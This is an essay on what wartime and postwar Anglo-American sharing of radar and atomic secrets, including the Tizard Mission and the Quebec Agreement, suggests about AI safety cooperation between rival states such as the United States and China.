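# What Wartime and Postwar Allied Technology Sharing Teaches About AI Safety Cooperation Between Rivals

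## What was shared between 1940 and 1958, and why compare it with AI?

Between 1940 and 1958 Britain and the United States shared some of their most secret military science. The exchange began during the Second World War, narrowed, reopened, closed again after the war and resumed in stages. The two most important subjects were radar, which finds aircraft and ships by bouncing radio waves off them, and the atomic bomb. British officials gave their bomb research the cover name Tube Alloys, and the two governments called the technical information that passed between them "interchange".

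The main turns came in this order:

- 1940, opening: In the autumn the British physicist Henry Tizard took a cargo of secrets to Washington, among them the cavity magnetron, which made radar small enough to fit in aircraft, and asked for American industrial help in return, as Evanson recounts in *The Tizard Mission*.
- 1942, restriction: In December the committee in charge of the American bomb project proposed to give Britain only the information that British teams could use at once, a policy that its chairman, Vannevar Bush, set out in the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942).
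- 1943, restoration: On 19 August President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which reopened interchange under a Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members.
- 1946, cut-off: The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, created a legal category of "restricted data" and ended most nuclear exchange with other countries, Britain included.
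- 1948, partial return: On 7 January the three governments adopted a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement short of a treaty, and agreed on nine areas in which information could pass, according to the State Department official Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.
- 1958, restoration: On 3 July the two governments signed the *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy*, which the United Nations Treaty Series printed in 1959, and with it resumed the exchange of secret information about the design of atomic weapons.

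### AI safety research and capability transfer

A similar argument about sharing is now going on over artificial intelligence. Many experts want rival governments, chiefly the United States and China, to cooperate on AI safety, while others see any such cooperation as a national security risk (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

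AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or to test or verify their safety. One example is testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Capabilities research is meant to make systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. Some work clearly belongs to one category, but a single piece of work can serve both purposes.

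The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, and at that stage it will continue an insult as readily as a polite answer. People then compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from those comparisons to predict what people will like, and engineers adjust the first model until its answers score well. The resulting model is less likely to abuse its user or explain how to make a poison, and it is also much better at doing what the user asks. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) cites a case in which a model trained this way beat its base version on virtually all evaluations. The technique has been public for years, so nobody needs a treaty to get it. But if one country had discovered it in secret and passed it to a rival as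 a safety measure, the rival would also have gained a better product.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects capabilities externalities. A less obvious example is work to make a model more truthful, because a model can become more truthful just by getting more facts right, which is a general capability. The paper suggests narrower goals, such as calibration, which means matching a model's stated confidence to how often it is correct. It also recommends that researchers report how their work affected both capabilities and safety.

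An official deciding what research to send abroad would have to look at what a method does, because a safety label is a poor guide. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that people tend to count whatever a safety team releases as safety research, and that companies can present ordinary gains in ability as safety progress when the safety score they choose rises with ability.

Capability transfer is a gain in a rival's ability to build or use powerful AI that results from cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues count the rival's relative gain as one of four risks, along with a general advance in dangerous capabilities, the leak of sensitive information and openings for sabotage. The definition covers use because an army will hesitate to field a system it cannot trust, so a method that makes the system dependable has military value even if it doesn't raise the system's test scores. *The Nuclear Analogy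 in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares the two technologies, includes a related worry that investment in safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of a meeting of scientists from different parts of the world, argues that strategic competitors can exchange certain safety findings without strengthening each other, because some safety advances bring little competitive edge. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for aircraft orders but work together on safety information and standards. The comparison is fair for commercial competition, but neither manufacturer has to worry that the other will use a safety improvement to win a war. A closer precedent would involve a technology whose secrets had military value,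 and officials who had to decide, item by item, what to hand over.

Nuclear history has both, which is part of its appeal to people who study AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that they are drawn to it as a precedent for a technology that forced governments to rethink strategy under grave global risk. They also concede that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy.

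### The arrangements that carried the exchange

Anglo-American sharing relied on a few devices that anyone designing an AI exchange would probably reach for too.

Reciprocity is an arrangement in which each side's disclosures depend on what the other gives, at once or over time. The two sides can contribute different things, as in 1940, when Britain offered science and wanted manufacturing capacity in return. But both sides have to keep giving, and by early 1943 the British thought the Americans had stopped. Churchill (1943), in a telegram in the *Hopkins Papers*, complained to Roosevelt's assistant Harry Hopkins that the American War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs."

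The Quebec Agreement contained a secrecy carve-out, a rule that marks off what stays secret so that the rest can be shared. Scientists of the two countries who worked on the same part of the problem could exchange research in full, but for the design and running of large plants the governments would make special arrangements case by case. Such a rule works only as well as the two categories can be separated. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leader of the American project, had warned Bush in a December 1942 letter that the line between research and development was "nebulous" and that often the same people did both. Wellerstein (2012) discusses the letter in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*. Anyone who tries to share safety research with a rival while withholding capabilities research will face a similar problem, because some work, such as human feedback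 training, is hard to assign to either category.

Personnel exchange means placing one side's scientists in the other side's laboratories, or having both work together on a task. Fakley's *The British Mission* (1983) records that after the Quebec Agreement, about 35 British scientists joined a team at Berkeley, California, and 19 went to Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. They joined existing American groups rather than forming a separate British section, but at Los Alamos the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry were closed to them.

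People who work side by side pick up tacit knowledge, which is know-how that documents do not capture and that passes mainly from person to person. They learn which measurements to distrust, for example, or how an experienced colleague approaches a calculation that isn't working. This makes personnel exchange a powerful way to share knowledge, but hard to control for a side that wants to keep something back. Fakley, a scientist in the British Ministry of Defence, thought that Britain's postwar weapons programme would have gone very differently without the wartime collaboration. When the two countries compared notes in 1958, after eleven years of separate work, they found their weapons technology remarkably similar. The comparison cannot show how much of that similarity came from memory and habit, how much from papers, and how much from British scientists simply being good at physics. Information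 also went further than either government intended, because one of the 19 British scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy.

### Where the comparison is weak

Three differences limit how much the British and American experience can prove about AI.

Britain and the United States were allies with a common enemy. Roosevelt and Churchill justified the Quebec Agreement by "our common safety in the present War" and promised never to use the bomb against each other. Bush's 1942 report stated more bluntly that allied nations presumably had only one reason to exchange military secrets freely, which was to help win the war they were both fighting. Even the 1958 agreement made cooperation conditional on both countries taking part in a shared defence arrangement. Washington and Beijing have no such alliance or common enemy. American policymakers regard China as their main competitor in AI and have restricted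 its access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes. By Bush's test the two would share nothing, unless a common danger from AI itself could give them a reason to, as Germany gave Britain and the United States in 1943.

Even the wartime allies had limited trust in each other. Wellerstein notes that Conant and Bush suspected the British of wanting atomic knowledge for scientific and commercial prestige after the war, and Conant was ready to shut them out of most of the project. Since sharing was this fragile between allies, it is likely to be more fragile between rivals. The history is weaker evidence that arrangements that worked between allies would also work between rivals, since they may have worked only because the parties were allies.

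The two cases also differ in who holds the secrets. In the 1940s governments did. Scientists under contract to the American bomb project signed over the rights to their inventions, and in 1946 Congress gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and all plants able to make bomb quantities of it. Congress also directed the President to give the Commission the government's technical information on the subject. When Roosevelt promised Churchill access to research, his own administration controlled that research. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that in the United States, companies now seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI systems. A president who agreed to share frontier AI safety findings with China would therefore first have to get them from private firms.

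The contrast between states and companies is less clear than it looks, because the two are connected. The U.S. government has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* also quotes research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A firm that shared its findings with a Chinese counterpart might believe it was acting privately, but neither government would necessarily agree.

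Private control can also make sharing easier. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, while their governments have cooperated far less. Companies have long worked across the border too, in a way that had no parallel in wartime atomic research. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory the American company set up in China in 1998, introduced deep residual networks, a way of building networks with many more layers, which advanced the whole field.

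Building a bomb took uranium and enormous plants as well as knowledge. In December 1942 Bush's committee put the cost of the American programme at around $400 million, including $150 million for a single plant of 4,600 units to separate one kilogram of explosive uranium a day. The committee thought an efficient bomb would need about 25 kilograms. A year later the estimate for the whole project had passed a billion dollars, and British spending in 1943 came to about half a million pounds, by Fakley's account. Even with every American secret, Britain could still have had no bomb by 1945. The British studied building one alone and concluded that they could not finish in time to affect the war in Europe.

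AI gives much less protection of this kind. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are a computer file, so anyone who copies the file has the model. A researcher can also explain a good training method to someone from another country in a conversation. Some physical barrier remains because developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train the strongest models, and American export controls rely on this. The controls have raised costs for Chinese developers. They have also pushed those developers towards models and software that do more with less computing power, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. Methods that save computing power are most useful to the side that is short of chips, so leaking one through a safety exchange would make the chip controls somewhat less effective.

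The Anglo-American record needs supplementing with cases in which the United States dealt with adversaries, mainly because Britain and the United States were allies rather than rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Later in the Cold War, the two countries worked together on ways to verify arms agreements. They had no common enemy in these cases, but the other two differences from AI remain, because both governments still owned their nuclear secrets and building a bomb still took much more than knowing how.

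## Why did Britain give away its secrets in 1940, and what did it get?

Britain first tried to trade military secrets with the United States one at a time and got almost nothing. It badly wanted the Norden bombsight, an American device for aiming bombs accurately from high altitude, but the heads of the U.S. Army and Navy kept refusing. Britain also offered ASDIC, its equipment for finding submarines by sound. That offer also failed, according to Sherman (2016) in *The First Americans*, because the naval technology the United States might have given in return was either less advanced than Britain's or could not legally be shared with foreign armed forces.

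By the summer of 1940 the British were asking the Americans for less and less. *Norden Bomb Sight* (1940) is a note of 26 June for the British ambassador to use in a talk with President Roosevelt. Its author suspected that the Germans already had drawings of the Norden, and claimed that Britain now had a sight just as good but could not make it quickly enough. The note asked the Americans to release some Nordens or, if they would not, the stabilising unit alone or perhaps some out-of-date models.

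### Gift or bargain

British scientists, above all A. V. Hill, took a different approach. Hill, a physiologist, Member of Parliament and joint secretary of the Royal Society, went to Washington early in the war as an adviser to the British air attaché. He found that American scientists were eager to help but were hindered by Army and Navy secrecy rules. He concluded that Britain should offer a complete exchange of scientific and technical information, and had an assurance "on very high authority" that Roosevelt would agree. The ambassador, Lord Lothian, cabled London for permission to make the offer. According to *International Science & Military Security*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, Hill waited seven weeks for an answer and then gave up.

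The official history attributes this to lack of interest as much as to caution. British departments were already telling American visitors a good deal, and the War Office had given them information on all equipment that had reached production. But Britain had serious reasons to hold back. The United States was neutral, and its factories had looser security than British ones. *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* (Brittain, 1985) notes that the British hesitated to share the magnetron in particular because they feared the design would reach German intelligence. Britain would also lose the chance to trade a secret for something else once it had shared it.

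Winston Churchill, who became prime minister in May 1940, knew about radar from his years on an air defence committee and at first doubted that Britain should share it. By June his military leaders had come to favour sharing it. On 30 June Churchill let the air minister go ahead, but insisted on hearing beforehand which secrets Britain would share. *Top Secret Exchange* (Zimmerman, 1996), the main history of the mission, describes Churchill's role as prominent but remarkably inconsistent.

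On 8 July, Lothian wrote to Roosevelt that the British government would welcome "an immediate and general interchange of secret technical information", especially on very short radio waves. It did not want "a bargain of any description". A small British party would come and give full details of any equipment that interested the Americans, without asking for promises first. But Lothian also told Roosevelt what Britain hoped for in return. It wanted to discuss certain American secrets, and it was probably even more anxious to use "the full resources of the radio industry" in the United States.

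Roosevelt's cabinet discussed the British proposal on 11 July. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, both supported it, but Stimson attached a condition. In June Congress had forbidden the sale of military equipment abroad unless the heads of the Army and Navy certified that the United States did not need it. Stimson insisted that the two service heads also approve anything the British wanted to buy from American industry, so that British orders would not slow American rearmament. In its letter of acceptance, dated 29 July, the State Department included this condition and agreed to talks without promising any production.

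On 25 July, the War Cabinet told the armed services to list what they would hand over, and made clear that they must disclose fully. Henry Tizard, who had guided the development of British radar before the war, became head of the mission on 1 August. He summed up his policy as "to tell them what they want to know". Under his written terms, he had to get information as well as give it, but could not make one depend on the other.

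Tizard carried a list of what Britain was offering and a list of what it wanted. The offers were specific: radar, anti-submarine devices, a predictor gunsight, the jet engine, the manufacture of the explosive RDX, and much else. The requests were vague because the departments that wrote them knew little about American work and assumed that the Americans had been investigating the same things. The Admiralty asked for "reciprocal information" on radar and ASDIC. The air authorities made about a dozen requests, but the only device they named was the Norden sight.

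The two governments' ignorance of each other's secrets was a strong practical argument against bargaining. Neither could judge the value of a secret that the other had not yet described, and describing it properly would have meant giving most of it away.

### The meetings

Tizard travelled ahead of his team and reached Washington, via Ottawa, on 22 August. He met Roosevelt on the 26th and Stimson the next day. On the 29th he briefed the War Department on Chain Home, the coastal radar stations then warning British fighters of German raids, and on a signalling system that let ground controllers tell British aircraft from German ones.

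Brigadier General Joseph Mauborgne, the head of the Army Signal Corps, asked Tizard for a few more minutes, and they talked until lunch. Mauborgne then invited him to the Army's radar centre at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, to see the SCR-268, a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns. At this early stage of the mission, the Americans had responded to a British disclosure with one of their own within days, without bargaining.

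The rest of the team crossed the Atlantic on the liner *Duchess of Richmond*, which also carried British crews for the first of fifty old American destroyers. Roosevelt was trading the destroyers for the right to build bases on British territory. The two governments were therefore able to strike an explicit bargain that summer, but they avoided one over science.

The team landed at Halifax on 6 September and reached Washington on the 11th. In the following days the British described their ground, ship and airborne radar, and the Americans demonstrated their own equipment at the Naval Research Laboratory. American officers also sent written questions. On 4 October, for example, Army intelligence asked about proximity fuses, which set off a bomb or shell when it comes close to its target, and the mission sent seven reports five days later.

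The most important meeting took place at the Wardman Park Hotel, where members of the team told Alfred Loomis about the cavity magnetron. Loomis was a Wall Street banker who ran a private physics laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. He also chaired the Microwave Committee of the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that Roosevelt had set up in June to develop weapons. Evanson dates the meeting to 19 September. Sherman puts it on the evening of the 11th, which is less likely because the team had just arrived.

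Two of the British physicists, Edward Bowen and John Cockcroft, then took the device and its blueprints to Tuxedo Park and demonstrated it. A few days later, Loomis went to Washington to tell Stimson, his cousin. Stimson wrote in his diary that, according to Loomis, the Americans could now start "two years ahead of where we were".

### What the magnetron did

A radar set times the echo of a short radio pulse. Its beam gets narrower as the wavelength gets shorter or the aerial gets wider, so long waves need a very large aerial to form a narrow beam. Chain Home, on the ground, could work with a broad beam. An aircraft has room only for a small aerial. Early airborne sets used a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, which made their beams so wide that much of each pulse hit the ground. The strong echo from the ground hid any aircraft farther away than the ground itself, so a night fighter at 15,000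 feet could detect aircraft only about three miles ahead.

With the same aerial, waves of 10 centimetres make the beam fifteen times narrower. The difficulty was generating them with enough power. John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, solved this in early 1940. Their magnetron was a metal block with a ring of small cavities cut into it. Electrons left a heated rod in the middle, and a magnet bent their paths past the mouths of the cavities. This produced radio waves inside, much as blowing across the mouth of a whistle produces a note. The size of the cavities determined the wavelength.

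The magnetron that Tizard's team brought produced pulses of about 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of about 10 centimetres. The klystron tubes that the Americans were using at such wavelengths produced about 10 watts. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a thousand times the power multiplies the range by about 5.6, other things being equal. That was enough to turn a laboratory experiment into a usable weapon.

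The Americans already had working radar. U.S. Navy engineers had tested a 1.5-metre set on the battleship *New York* in 1939, and later that year an Army set detected aircraft at 100 miles. Loomis's committee had already concluded that centimetre waves were promising but unusable without a more powerful source, which the British then brought.

### What each side kept back

The Americans did not release the Norden. At the end of October, the U.S. Army released a different secret sight, made by Sperry, according to *American Bombsights for Britain*, a press report from Washington. This may have been a better deal than it sounds, since Searle (1989), in *The bombsight war*, judged the Sperry faster and easier to use than the Norden. Still, the British air authorities did not get the one device they had asked for by name while they were handing over their best radar.

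The British had reservations of their own. They would not discuss forthcoming operations, and late in 1940 the War Cabinet suggested that especially secret apparatus made in America for Britain be split among several firms, each making different parts, so that fewer people would understand the whole. Commercial rights were another obstacle. When the U.S. Navy asked for complete drawings of a British gun turret, it was told that there were between 1,500 and 2,000 drawings and that the patents would have to be settled first.

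Some secrets that Britain offered still failed to reach the right people. The jet engine was on Tizard's list, but when General Arnold, the head of the Army's air forces, heard in the spring of 1941 that Britain had built one and was about to fly it, he reacted with "complete shock", according to the official history.

Codebreaking was the largest exception on both sides. At the end of August an American general in London, George Strong, raised the possibility of exchanging work on German, Italian and Japanese codes. The U.S. Army liked the idea, but the Navy's first answer was "an emphatic 'No'", because its officers feared that American methods would help the British read American messages. In October Stimson got Roosevelt's approval for an exchange that excluded America's own ciphers. The British were just as wary. Their codebreakers at Bletchley Park had begun to read German military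 messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, and in November their chief, Alastair Denniston, argued against handing over this work "unreservedly".

It made sense for Tizard to be more open about the magnetron than Denniston was about Enigma. A leak about the magnetron would have given the Germans a good radar, but the British would still have had theirs. If the Germans had learned that Britain was reading Enigma, they could have changed their ciphers and made the secret worthless.

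### What Britain received

American industry took up the magnetron quickly. Loomis called in the leading electronics manufacturers, and the first production order followed about a month after Tizard went home in early October. Britain still had to pay for American arms. *North American Supply*, another volume of the official history, explains that under the Neutrality Act a country at war could buy them only for cash and had to carry them away in non-American ships. By 1 October Britain had already placed orders worth $1.6 billion, nearly all for aircraft, guns and ammunition unrelated to Tizard's secrets. The mission gave Britain a new and better product to buy, but a separate organisation handled the purchases.

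The mission also urged the Americans to specialise in microwaves and set up a large laboratory to develop them. The National Defense Research Committee had no power to run laboratories, so it gave a contract to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which met the British requirements because it was near the sea and an airfield and already had people who knew the subject. Loomis provided the initial money, according to MIT News's *How the Tizard Mission paved the way for research at MIT* (2015). The laboratory opened in November 1940 as the Radiation Laboratory, a name chosen to hide its radar work. Bowen joined its staff as British liaison officer and outlined the specification for a centimetre-wave radar for night fighters.

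The laboratory grew from 450 people at the end of 1941 to about 4,000 in 1944, and designed about 150 radar sets. It traded information freely with its British counterpart, the Telecommunications Research Establishment, and later opened a branch on the British site. The two countries also worked together on jamming enemy radar. When Harvard set up a laboratory for this in 1942, they agreed that it would work on longer-term problems while the British, who were closer to the fighting, dealt with urgent ones. In 1944 the Royal Air Force was protecting its bombers with jammers based on American equipment. Britain gained a lot from the 1940 disclosures, but these gains came years later and nobody could have written them into a contract at the time.

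Britain opened the British Central Scientific Office in Washington to keep the exchange going after Tizard left, and the office handled most of the liaison from January 1941. Its first director was the physicist Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist. Darwin chose breadth over depth, and his reports home mixed precise detail with hearsay in case some of the hearsay proved useful. In the spring of 1941, the Americans left a scientist named Hovde in London to run a matching office. British and American visitors also exchanged early atomic research in this period.

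The two offices soon came to concentrate on collecting what their own sides wanted to know, and each gave out some of its own country's information to get more in return. In effect, they were bargaining again, but at a much lower level and between people who saw each other often and did not keep strict track of what each side owed.

The Washington office never had more than eleven people, and for a time it nearly withered. Darwin went home after about six months without a permanent successor, some officials in London saw the office as little more than a post office for technical papers, and its overworked secretary resigned in 1942. The office recovered that autumn, when London gave it more staff and moved it to a ministry with no research projects of its own. American firms often shared information with it generously, even before the United States entered the war. But the office tried hard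 to get process information, mainly from makers of heavy chemicals, and never did.

### Did generosity produce reciprocity?

Tizard reported that the British willingness to tell everything had deeply impressed the Americans, and that they had been equally generous in return. The official history agrees that British frankness "made bargaining unnecessary", and Zimmerman likewise holds that the United States reciprocated because British generosity overwhelmed it. Tizard was not a neutral judge of his own mission, but the sequence of events supports him. Item-by-item trading had failed for years before the free offer gave the British access to American laboratories within weeks.

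The American view was slightly different. Loomis told Stimson that the War Department's frankness had enabled the British to be candid and had also made the U.S. Navy more open. Each side apparently believed that it had gone first. That is probably healthy for an exchange, but it makes it hard to tell what each side's generosity caused.

Britain also had less to lose by sharing than "generosity" implies. It could not make enough of the new equipment itself, and Lothian had said openly that access to the American radio industry mattered more than American secrets. Keeping the magnetron design in Britain would have helped win fewer battles than letting American factories build thousands of sets from it. The Americans had reasons other than gratitude to build the Radiation Laboratory. They were rearming, and the magnetron solved a problem their own committee had already identified. The laboratory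 is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity. Better evidence is that the Americans took a British officer onto its staff and kept sending results back to Britain.

The British lead would not have lasted either. Engineers had known a simpler kind of magnetron since 1916, and capable American teams were already looking for a strong source of centimetre waves. If Loomis was right about the two years, the secret would have lost most of its value by late 1942. It made sense to share it while doing so could still earn goodwill.

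The hope of learning American secrets explains less of Britain's decision. Tizard's list of requests shows that it was a real motive at the start, but Sherman reports that the mission found British defence research to be generally well ahead. If Britain had been sharing mainly to receive science in return, that discovery should have made it less eager to share. Instead, it made American industrial capacity seem more important.

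Britain also had the larger political aim of bringing the United States into the war. *Courting a Reluctant Ally* (Florence, 2004), a study of naval intelligence, treats Britain's pursuit of cooperation as part of that effort. In the foreword, Thomas Brooks, a former head of U.S. naval intelligence, writes that the British were willing to share their secrets even if they got nothing in return. On this reading, Britain wanted an ally more than it wanted any particular American secret.

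Two further episodes show how closely openness was tied to supply. In October 1940 an American military report suggested that Britain was short of pilots rather than aircraft, which threatened its deliveries. Henry Morgenthau, the U.S. Treasury Secretary, who handled British requests, asked for the full figures on aircraft production and losses, and London sent them at once for Roosevelt and three of his cabinet to see. In December, however, British ministers showed that they were prepared to bargain. A committee of supply ministers drew up rules for future disclosures. If Britain did not need American firms to make a device, the decision to share it would depend on how helpful the Americans were being over supplies at the time. Lothian had already warned that any new formality might look like a retreat. In January 1941 Roosevelt's administration sent Congress the Lend-Lease Bill, which would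 let Britain have American arms without paying cash. With those supplies in prospect, the committee dropped nearly all its restrictions.

The best evidence that sharing a secret can persuade the other side to share comes from an American gift to Britain. In September 1940 U.S. Army codebreakers broke Purple, the cipher that protected Japan's most important diplomatic messages, and they built a copy of the machine behind it. Early in 1941 four American officers took a copy to Bletchley Park, where the British had ruled out any discussion of Enigma. After receiving it, the British changed their minds and explained how they were reading German messages. But gratitude may not have been the main reason. Denniston had written the previous November that Britain might tell an American visitor more if the visitor made a good impression, and a working Purple machine showed that the Americans were good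 at codebreaking.

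## Why did atomic sharing break down in 1942, and how did the Quebec Agreement restore it?

In the summer of 1941 British scientists knew more than the Americans about how to build an atomic bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, had calculated the year before that a bomb would need about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Physicists had assumed it would take tons. In July 1941 a government committee code-named MAUD reported that a bomb was practical and could be ready by the end of 1943. Washington's first reaction was lukewarm. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Bush and Conant wondered whether the American work should continue at all.

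They soon changed their minds, and on 11 October Roosevelt wrote to Churchill to suggest coordinating the two countries' work or even conducting it jointly. Churchill took almost two months to send a noncommittal reply (Wilson, 2014, reviewing Graham Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb*). The British thought they were ahead and doubted that the Americans could keep a secret, although a Soviet agent in London, John Cairncross, had already given Moscow the MAUD report. Churchill's scientific adviser, the Oxford physicist Lord Cherwell, had also warned him that whoever owned a uranium separation plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much Cherwell trusted a neighbour, he did not want to be "completely at his mercy".

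Britain turned down what was probably the best offer it ever received on the bomb, a joint programme with the United States, because it expected to stay ahead. The two programmes therefore stayed separate, though their scientists continued to exchange results.

Britain's lead was gone within a year. The Americans had entered the war and were spending more than Britain could match, while Tube Alloys lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. British scientists who visited the United States in 1942 were astonished at the pace. On 30 July Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". He argued that Britain still had something to contribute to a merger but would soon have little or nothing. By then Bush and Conant had decided they could manage without British help. In the autumn Stimson, whose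 War Department was taking over the project, saw no reason to share more than he had to when the United States was doing ninety percent of the work.

### The use test

Conant argued for restricting atomic sharing in his letter to Bush of 14 December 1942, and Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* repeated the argument almost word for word the next day. Both men assumed that allies exchange military secrets only to help win the war. Britain had told the Americans it would not build full-scale plants at home or in Canada during the war, so they concluded that American knowledge about manufacturing uranium-235 or plutonium, the two possible bomb materials, could not help Britain fight.

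The report then assessed what the United States would lose if Britain retaliated. It would lose news of the British process for separating uranium, but the Americans had already decided to go ahead without waiting for the British trials. It might also lose the help of Hans von Halban, a refugee physicist whose group was moving from England to Canada. He had perhaps thought harder than anyone about heavy-water reactors. Canada might also refuse to export heavy water from a plant at Trail, British Columbia, which the United States had paid for. The plant was due to make half a ton a month, and the Americans expected to be making several times as much themselves by January 1944. Losing the Trail supply would slow the project "but not cripple it". The effect of losing Canadian uranium ore was less certain, because nobody yet knew how much the United States could mine in Colorado.

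It also concluded that a cut-off would be fair. Its reasons were that the basic ideas were common to both countries and to Germany, that each side had borrowed so much from the other on uranium separation that nobody could say who owed more, and that plutonium was an American discovery. This reasoning left out a good deal, including the MAUD report, which had done much to get the American project moving.

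Bush's committee set out three options: end all interchange, share everything, or share only what the recipient could use now. It recommended the third and worked out what it would mean in each field:

- Electromagnetic separation uses magnets to sort charged uranium atoms by weight. The British were not working on this method, so they would receive nothing.
- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. Both countries were working on it, so the American firms building the plant could talk freely to the British teams on the same project.
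- Plutonium is made in a nuclear reactor, and heavy water helps some reactors to run. Scientists could exchange research on both, but the British would see neither the plants nor the designs for them.
- Bomb design would take place in a new secret laboratory, and nothing about it would pass.

The seemingly neutral rule depended entirely on what Britain happened to be doing at the end of 1942. Bush's own report said Britain had no plans for a full-scale plant because it was short of men and materials and was now relying on the Americans for that part of the work. Under the new rule, Britain lost its claim to information about this expensive stage because it had left the work to its ally. The rule was also circular, since Britain could hardly start work on electromagnetic separation, and so qualify for information about it, without first knowing something about the method. A similar test for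 AI safety research would give a country no claim to findings about a kind of system it had not yet begun to build.

Roosevelt approved the restriction at the end of December. According to *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein, 1975), he was willing to let it slow the bomb project, partly because he wrongly believed that a treaty obliged Britain to pass American nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union.

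American officials went further than the December plan when they began applying the rule in January 1943. They stopped giving the British information about the physical and chemical properties of plutonium, which looks very much like the research the plan had allowed. They also withheld information about fast neutrons, the particles that drive the explosion in a bomb. This delayed an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal that was trying to design a reactor. Britain responded by no longer sending scientists to the United States, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. The partial restriction had become a complete break within a few months, with each side seeing its own steps as reasonable responses to the other's.

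### What each side suspected

Britain's main objection was that the Americans had broken a promise. In June 1942, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, to share information on the bomb without restriction, but they had not written the agreement down. Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, observes that this allowed the Americans who ran the project to be unaware of the policy, or to pretend they were.

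Bush and his colleagues suspected that Britain wanted American know-how for commercial use after the war. Reactors might one day generate electricity, and Wallace Akers, the director of Tube Alloys, came from Imperial Chemical Industries, Britain's largest chemical company. Bush told Hopkins that the policy was to inform people "who need it and can use it now" for the war effort, not those who wanted the information out of general interest or for peacetime purposes.

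The British had the same suspicion of the Americans. Hopkins told the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, that some American officials expected to return to jobs in big business and were keen to keep control of commercial atomic energy. Kimball quotes the historian Robin Edmonds, who thought the Americans saw the British as trying to profit cheaply from a huge American enterprise, while the British saw the Americans as seeking a monopoly.

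The Americans were right that Britain was looking beyond the war, but they mistook its aim for a commercial one. Cherwell told them in May 1943 that Britain was interested in the bomb itself, chiefly to restrain the Soviet Union after the war. His explanation addressed the commercial suspicion but hardly helped the British case under the use test, which ruled out postwar military purposes as firmly as commercial ones. When Bush reported the conversation to Roosevelt, Bush thought the president found Cherwell's attitude astounding. Kimball doubts this, because Roosevelt often let visitors believe that he agreed with them.

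### From Casablanca to Quebec

Churchill raised the matter with the Americans at the Casablanca conference in January 1943. On the 23rd he telegraphed Anderson that he was receiving personal assurances, but that it was thought better not to send instructions by telegraph (Churchill Archives Centre catalogue, 1943). Nothing changed, and in February he began writing to Hopkins. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* shows that he got little back. On 24 February Hopkins asked him to explain what the misunderstanding was, and Churchill sent a full history three days later. He asked again on 20 March, and Hopkins promised a reply soon. In mid-April, after a query from the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, Hopkins promised a reply by the following Monday.

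Churchill's fallback was for Britain to build the bomb alone, and he took studies of the idea with him when he sailed for Washington in May. In these studies, a diffusion plant that made a kilogram of uranium-235 a day might cost £50 million to build, and the whole project would need some 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel. The Tube Alloys staff unanimously recommended approaching the Americans again first. Building the bomb alone was also a weak threat, because anyone in Washington who knew the state of the British economy could see what it would cost Britain.

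Britain still had a few people whom the Americans wanted. By March 1943, Bush and Conant had concluded that some parts of the project would benefit from British help, and that James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and one or two others would be useful enough in bomb design to justify sharing its secrets with them. The company building the American diffusion plant also wanted British comments on the plant's design. The Americans therefore had something to gain from a settlement, though this was far from the equal partnership that Roosevelt had offered in 1941.

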